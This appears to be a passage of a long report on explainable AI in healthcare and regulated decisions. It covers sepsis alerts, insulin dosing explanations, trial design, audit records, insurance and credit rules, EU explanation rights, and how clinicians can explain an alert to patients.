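Like Epic's model, Sepsis Watch uses clinicians' actions as inputs, including whether they have measured lactate or given antibiotics, because this made its predictions more accurate. A doctor who suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test could therefore raise the patient's score, then mistake the higher score for independent confirmation. Listing the model's inputs in the alert would be enough to warn the doctor.

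*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS in their daily work at a 285-bed community hospital. When the study began, the system had been running for 11 months in the emergency department and six months on the wards. These clinicians had experience using such a system, whereas the Australian clinicians had to imagine how their needs would change with experience.

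*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of what health professionals say about treating sepsis, found that nurses and doctors saw machine learning alerts as support and kept responsibility for the decision themselves. Some complained about the algorithms' opacity, but also about false alarms, low precision and complexity. Clinicians valued predictions when the data were unclear and when the alert came with specific actions.

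Sivaraman and colleagues suggest why clinicians accepted TREWS and Sepsis Watch more readily than advice on treatment. Developers can test sepsis predictions against later diagnoses, the alerts help staff coordinate care, and clinicians who distrust an alert can easily ignore it. Advice on fluids and vasopressors is harder to validate because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different dose.

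*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system in which nurses also receive the alerts, and reports lower mortality. The nurses passed about 55% of alerts on to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The paper suggests this as one way the system may have saved lives. But the nurses may have passed on the most obvious cases, which physicians would have treated quickly anyway. Either way, a nurse who knows about a seizure can tell the physician when passing on the alert.

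### Insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital

Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has had an AI system that recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors see the recommended dose and can click to open an explanation, which lists the ten factors that contributed most to it.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how developers worked with three endocrinologists to align the explanations with medical knowledge. For example, they discouraged explanations in which a rise in blood glucose lowered the recommended dose. The share of factors that experts judged correct in kind, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The correction makes the explanations more medically plausible, but it could also make them less faithful to the dosing model. If the model did lower the dose when glucose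 was high, the correction would tend to hide a dangerous fault from the doctor.

The developers tested the system with eight doctors and 40 patients' records. The three stages in the table were at least a week apart. Three specialists set the reference doses.

| What doctors saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Record and AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
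| Record, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement over working alone was statistically significant only when doctors saw the explanation as well as the dose. The paper suggests, based on this result, that doctors may need explanations before they will use the AI. But seeing the dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and seeing the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12, and neither reduction was significant by itself. These figures suggest that the explanation helped about as much as the dose, if it helped at all. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, because all the doctors completed the stages in the same order. Less experienced doctors accounted for most of the gain.

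When the explanations were shuffled, much of the benefit disappeared or turned into harm, especially for junior doctors, so the doctors were paying attention to the content. However, the benefit score combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop could mean that doctors sensibly became less confident when they read nonsense. A bad explanation can also discourage a doctor from using a good dose.

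The study compared the doctors' doses with the specialists' doses, but did not measure whether patients' blood glucose was better controlled. The data from the system's use on the wards don't show whether the explanation improved glucose control either, because the paper doesn't compare patients whose doctors opened it with patients whose doctors didn't.

### Benefits without an explanation

*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads images where patients receive care, such as village clinics, emergency departments and mobile X-ray vans. Fifteen didn't mention explainability. Three used explanation methods but didn't report showing the results to clinicians. Only two showed explanations to users. Radiologists working with mobile tuberculosis screening vans in India saw heatmaps, and health workers in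 Madagascar saw boxes with confidence scores around parasite eggs in microscope images.

None of the 20 studies tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it influenced their decisions. None measured patients' health afterwards, although three enrolled more than 5,000 people each. Wadie and colleagues argue that doctors can't critically evaluate opaque advice, but their review contains no evidence for or against this.

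The review shows that health workers can do useful work with AI that gives no explanation for its output. In two small studies of blood clots in the leg, staff without ultrasound training used an AI-guided scanner after an hour's instruction and missed none of the clots. Neither study mentions explainability. The review rates 14 of its 20 studies as at high or very high risk of bias, so results in a clinic would probably be worse.

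If patients benefit from a system that gives no explanation, an explanation isn't necessary for that benefit. This supports London's argument that good trials are enough to justify using an opaque model, but it doesn't show that adding an explanation would be useless. Suppose a sepsis alert with no explanation prevents ten deaths in a hospital each year. It might prevent twelve if the screen also showed the age of the lactate result, or eight if a persuasive paragraph accompanied every false alarm. The hospital can't learn the effect of either addition from results for the alert alone.

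When a successful system does include something like an explanation, it is similarly hard to tell whether the explanation helped. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists in the AI group saw a risk score and marks on suspicious areas of the mammogram. They found more cancers with fewer readings than pairs of radiologists working without AI. But the AI also decided which mammograms needed two readers, and no group in the trial saw scores without marks. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested a language model that reviewed clinicians' notes and wrote comments when it detected a possible mistake. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors, but the comments combined a warning with the reasons for it, so the benefit could have come from either.

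### Randomising the explanation itself

To measure what an explanation adds in real care, a hospital would have to give all its clinicians the same AI advice and decide at random who also sees the explanation. The figures from Duke give an idea of how large such a trial would have to be. Before Sepsis Watch, 62% of septic patients in the emergency department got antibiotics within three hours. Suppose an explanation would raise this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of septic patients needed in each group is about

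n = 7.84 × [0.62 × 0.38 + 0.67 × 0.33] / 0.05² ≈ 1,430

Duke's emergency department saw 1,377 septic patients in six months, so it could finish the trial in about a year. A trial designed to detect a fall in mortality from 8.9% to 7.9% would need about 12,000 patients per group and take the same department nearly nine years. A trial of an explanation will therefore usually have to measure decisions rather than deaths, or include many hospitals.

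These numbers are optimistic because they apply only if the hospital can randomise individual patients. A nurse would then see some alerts with explanations and some without, and could apply what they learned from the explanations to the alerts that lacked them. Sendak and colleagues considered several ways of randomising Sepsis Watch and decided against them, partly because so few people used it that the groups would have influenced each other. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires more patients.

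The speed of antibiotic treatment would also be a poor measure of success by itself, because an explanation could increase it by leading doctors to treat every alert. The trial should therefore also count how many patients without sepsis got antibiotics.

Hospitals could start with a smaller study. When an alert depends on a lactate result more than three hours old, the software could display the time of the blood draw for a random half of patients. The hospital would then count how often doctors repeated the test within the hour and how often the new result changed the treatment. This information would be in the record within hours, so the hospital could learn whether doctors used the displayed time without waiting for a final diagnosis.

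## What compliance officers and patients need

A doctor with a sepsis alert has to decide what to do in the next hour. A compliance officer usually sees the case months later, after a complaint or during an audit. The officer must reconstruct how the decision was made, show that it followed the rules, and defend it. The patient may have to consent, refuse, ask for another opinion, or contest a decision that someone else has already made. The evidence on compliance officers' needs comes mostly from law, and the few experiments on patients mostly measure whether people liked an explanation.

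### The record of a decision

Suppose the doctor on the invented ward repeats the lactate test instead of giving antibiotics, and a relative later asks why nobody acted on the alert. The feature scores won't answer that. The compliance officer needs something like this record, whose details are also invented:

| What to record | Entry for the invented patient | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
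| Model and version | Ward sepsis model, version 3.1 | Whether the hospital had tested this version |
| Inputs, with times | Lactate and platelets 08:10, breathing rate 08:15, age 68 | Which data the model used, and how old they were |
| Output and display | 14:10: risk 12%, "give antibiotics", four feature scores | What the doctor saw |
| Rule or criterion | Ward protocol: in a stable patient, repeat a lactate more than three hours old before treating | Whether the decision followed the hospital's own rule |
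| Decision and person | 14:14: ward doctor overrode the alert and ordered a new lactate | Who was responsible |
| Stated reason | "Seizure just before blood draw. Blood pressure stable." | Whether the reason was sound on the facts at the time |

Software can fill in the first three rows automatically. It should save the input values themselves, because staff may later correct the chart. It should also save a copy of the screen, because the developer may update the model, and some explanation methods, including LIME, rely on random samples and can give a different explanation when rerun on the same case.

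The stated reason has to come from the doctor, which takes time. Duke's ceiling of four high-risk alerts an hour allows up to 96 a day, and typing a reason for each, at 30 seconds apiece, would take 48 minutes. A hospital may be tempted to ask for a reason only when a doctor overrides an alert. That would make agreeing quicker than overriding, and the hospital would have no record of the doctor's reasoning in cases of agreement, where automation bias is hardest to detect. Letting doctors choose from a short list of common reasons, for agreeing as well as overriding, would be a fairer compromise.

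A language model could draft the reason too, but then the record might contain the software's justification under the doctor's name. If the doctor never thought about the seizure until the draft mentioned it, the record should show that.

Doctors also have a stake in the record. Mansi and Riedl (2025) note in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to their patients. Earlier research had shown that legal worries affect physicians' decisions, but few researchers had asked how to design explanations that take those worries into account.

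An override looks bad afterwards if the patient turns out to have sepsis. At a 5% risk, one in 20 such patients will have it, so this will sometimes happen even to a doctor who follows a sensible rule. A record of what the doctor knew at 14:14 lets a reviewer judge the decision instead of the outcome. Without that record, giving everybody antibiotics is safer for the doctor.

### An insurer stops paying for care

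The record needs a row for the rule because a correct prediction can still be an unlawful reason to stop paying for care. In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility. Her insurer's model predicts that she will need 14 days of care, mainly because of her age, her injury and how well she could walk when she arrived. The insurer stops paying on day 14, although she lives alone and still can't get out of bed without help.

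Suppose she has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Section 422.101(c) of the Medicare Advantage rules requires the plan to base its decision about whether care is necessary on her own circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

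A predicted stay of 14 days describes patients like her. If 14 days is the median for that group, half of them need longer. The model can be right about the group without showing which half she belongs to, but her therapist can find that out by watching her try to stand up.

The reason the insurer gives also determines whether she can contest it. If the insurer writes that patients of her age with this injury usually go home within 14 days, she has little to argue with, because that may well be true. Suppose it instead writes that Medicare pays for such a stay only while she needs skilled nursing or therapy every day, and that a therapist's note from Tuesday describes her climbing stairs alone. She or her daughter can check both claims. If the note is about another patient, they can say so when they ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, as Medicare Advantage patients in this position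 may do.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Their software must consider each patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. The law is stricter about who decides, because software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation. The state may also inspect the software.

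Federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so a compliance officer in California first has to determine which rules apply to the patient.

Neither set requires feature scores. An auditor might use them to discover that a tool relies on something it shouldn't, but even a perfect explanation of why the model predicted 14 days would not justify ending this woman's care. A physician's signature is only a partial safeguard, because a reviewer who sees "14 days" before reading the notes may simply agree. The record should therefore show which notes the reviewer opened and what they found about the criterion.

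### Tools that could discriminate

Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money also have a duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using these tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but otherwise left the duty on decision support tools in place.

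The invented sepsis model uses age, so the duty applies to it. The rule doesn't forbid using age, and a model without it might serve older patients worse. But the hospital should be able to show that it looked for a problem. For that it needs results by age group, such as those Tuttle and colleagues reported for Epic's alerts, because one patient's feature score of +1 for age can't reveal such a problem.

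### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to give individual reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, a requirement now set out in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They were doing this long before hospitals had machine learning, so they have more experience of turning a score into a reason. The regulation would cover a loan to pay for dental treatment but not a decision about the treatment.

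A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to a regulatory circular in the Federal Register (2024). The circular describes the duty as a way to help prevent and expose discrimination, and to let people correct the lender's mistakes or improve their credit.

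The largest feature score may not satisfy this duty. A hypothetical lender adds up points for four factors and requires a total of 500. The applicant has 430. The average is 560 for all applicants and 510 for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 110 | 60 | 25 |
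| Length of credit history | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 140 | 15 | 10 |
| Recent loan applications | 100 | 10 | −5 |
| Total | 430 | 130 | 80 |

For a simple points system, SHAP scores measured against all applicants are the shortfalls in the third column with a minus sign, so debt ranks first. When the comparison is with people who narrowly got a loan, a short credit history ranks first. The official interpretations in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), allow either comparison and don't require a particular method. A lender should choose a method in advance and write it down. Otherwise, it could pick whichever reason is more convenient in each case.

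Fixing the top-ranked factor wouldn't get this person the loan either. Raising the debt points to the average would add 60, for a total of 490, which is still too low. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to tell applicants how to get approved, but an applicant could easily mistake the stated reason for that advice.

In more complicated models, the largest score, whether positive or negative, may belong to a factor that helped the applicant. If the model has six overlapping measures of debt, the method may split debt's influence among them, so that a less important factor ranks first. An input called "account behaviour index" may be the true cause of a refusal but far too vague to count as a specific reason. And if the applicant's income is below the lender's minimum, that is the reason for the refusal, whatever the model calculated. Similarly, age might have the highest feature score for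 the woman with the broken hip, but being 81 is not a ground for ending her care.

The CFPB told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to tick the nearest box on a sample form if it didn't match the real reason. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty they explained still applies, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

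Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that Circular 2026-03 of 5 May 2026 again told lenders that an opaque model is no excuse. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services to lenders, so a compliance officer should confirm the circular with the regulator before citing it. Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal: the end of liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes.

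### European rights to an explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

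The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

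In the sepsis case, such an explanation might read, "If your lactate had been normal, the program would have put your risk at 3% instead of 12%." To get the 3%, the hospital has to run the model again with a normal lactate value. The explanation would be clear and possibly sufficient in law, but it still explains the model and doesn't help the patient decide about antibiotics.

The patient may not be entitled to even that much. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that the GDPR's safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas in most clinical uses a human formally decides. Human oversight, which should protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. However, in an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on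 it. A patient could argue the same about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a score, but it is uncertain whether the ruling extends to medicine.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a separate right to people affected by a decision, whereas Articles 13 and 14 concern the hospital and the person overseeing the system. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision.

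This right, set out in Article 86 of the Act, covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Most clinical AI is instead high-risk through medical device law. Ankolekar presents the right more broadly, as covering high-risk systems in general, and notes that much medical device software is high-risk.

| System | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sepsis model that is high-risk only as a medical device | No |
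| Software that triages emergency patients | Yes |
| Software a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for healthcare services | Yes |
| Software that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes |

The rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then. Until the law changes or a court reads it more broadly, the invented patient would have to rely mostly on the ordinary duty to inform patients before treatment. That duty suits the patient better anyway, because it requires information about the antibiotics rather than the algorithm.

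### From a right to a usable answer

Ankolekar gives the example of a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and supplies a heatmap. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist can't answer from the heatmap.

More technical detail wouldn't solve this. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and Ankolekar cites research suggesting that patients who get too much technical information stop engaging with it and defer to the doctor. The article proposes telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its relevant limitations, and the alternatives. It would judge an explanation by whether the patient can answer questions on these points afterwards, rather than only by whether someone provided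 one, as a compliance check would.

This is close to the basis for action that a doctor needs. The main thing missing is what would change the recommendation. For the nodule, 87% means that about 13 in 100 such nodules would not be cancer, if the model is well calibrated. The patient will want to know whether a biopsy could confirm or rule out cancer before anyone operates.

Lawyers disagree about whether patients must also be told that AI was involved. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that they should be told whenever AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. US courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or the use of an outside service to read a scan as relevant to consent. Its proposed rule would not require a technical explanation or let patients veto the use of AI.

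Telling patients that AI was used takes little effort and respects them, but it is hard to say when a tool influences care enough to require disclosure. An alert that sends a nurse to the bedside probably doesn't need to be disclosed. If the alert is the only reason for offering antibiotics, the clinician should tell the patient. Learning only that "AI was involved" doesn't help a patient decide whether to accept the treatment, however.

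*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed. Human oversight was the main appeal, so it matters that the oversight is real. Ankolekar cites an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms, however experienced they were. So telling a patient that a doctor has checked the recommendation is a weaker assurance than telling them that the doctor examined them and looked at when their blood was taken.

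### What patients prefer

Philosophers often assume that doctors and patients want different kinds of explanation. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) write that physicians need causal detail to justify an intervention, while patients need an explanation in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a November 2026 study in which physicians and people standing in for patients read clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The patient stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result.

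Counterfactuals can help patients by showing what to watch for or what might change the plan. The EU Court of Justice also suggested this form of explanation. But "If you were 20 years younger, your risk would be lower" may be true of the model, and the patient still can't act on it. "If your lactate were lower, your risk would be lower" is worse, because it sounds like treatment advice. The most useful counterfactuals describe the doctor's plan, such as what will happen if the new blood test is normal.

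Earlier experiments at Michigan Technological University, published in 2021, show how far satisfaction and understanding can diverge. Eighty students each played a patient with stomach pain, diarrhoea and sore joints over six simulated weeks. A simulated AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the patient didn't improve, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. One group got no explanation, and another got a tutorial at the start on how the system worked, with a warning that its first diagnosis might be wrong. A third got reasons every week, with a chart of how likely each disease was.

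The reasons given each week raised satisfaction, most of all when the diagnosis changed. The tutorial did not raise satisfaction during those weeks, but at the end, the people who had seen it better understood that the system was eliminating possibilities and why its diagnosis had changed. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, they would have concluded that the tutorial had no benefit.

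It is also unclear whether keeping patients satisfied at that moment is good for them. The simulated AI had acted sensibly on the information it had, so losing trust in it would have been a mistake. With a bad system, the same reasons might discourage a patient from seeking a second opinion. The experiment couldn't test for this effect because the students had no way to seek one.

The form of an explanation can be as important as its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested how members of the public and medical students responded to explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a person's cancer risk. It compared SHAP charts with a simpler method that removes one factor at a time, shown either as a chart or as text. People felt they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. Once the researchers separated format from content, only the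 text version beat the SHAP charts, so the advantage probably came from using words.

The second Michigan Technological University experiment seems to show the opposite, since pictures and examples combined with written reasons satisfied people more than written reasons alone. The two results are compatible if patients want words first and a picture to go with them.

None of these studies tested whether patients made better choices, but Xu and colleagues found that fluent written reasons made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice. Columbia DBMI describes how a doctor may then have to diagnose a patient who arrives convinced of an AI's wrong answer and also talk them out of it. An explanation for patients should therefore make it easy to doubt the recommendation.

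### The sepsis recommendation in plain words

The doctor on the invented ward could tell the patient something like this, using the invented figures from earlier:

> "A computer program checks everyone on this ward for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to an infection. It has suggested antibiotics for you, partly because of a blood test from this morning. We took that blood just after your seizure, which can raise the result for an hour or two. Out of 100 people who set off this warning just after a seizure, about 5 have sepsis and 95 don't. I'd like to repeat the test now and see you again within the hour. If the result is still high, or your blood pressure drops, I'll recommend antibiotics straight away. If it's normal, I'd wait and watch you closely. The other choice is to start antibiotics now. That's safer if you do have sepsis, but if you don't, you could get side effects without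 any benefit. Tell us at once if you feel worse, start shivering or get short of breath. What matters most to you here?"

The doctor leaves out the feature scores and the 12%. A patient given both 12% and 5% would have to work out which to believe, when the doctor already has a good reason to prefer 5%. The 12% stays in the record, and a patient who asks what the computer calculated should be told. If the hospital had never measured how reliable the alerts are after a seizure, the doctor should say so instead of offering a figure.

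The account also lets patients and their families correct mistakes that they couldn't spot if they were told only that the risk is 12%. For example, a daughter who was there this morning might say that the seizure came after the blood test, which would strengthen the case for antibiotics.

This version suits a patient who is stable and clear-headed. If the patient is still confused after the seizure, the doctor should talk to a relative or whoever can legally decide for the patient. If the blood pressure is already falling, a much shorter version will do, because the doctor shouldn't delay treatment to explain an algorithm.

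The doctor can check whether the explanation worked by asking the patient to say in their own words what would lead to antibiotics. If the patient mentions the new blood test or the blood pressure, they have understood the plan. If they answer that it depends on the computer, the doctor should explain the plan again. Some patients will understand and still want antibiotics now, and the doctor should discuss that request and record it with the reason for the final decision.
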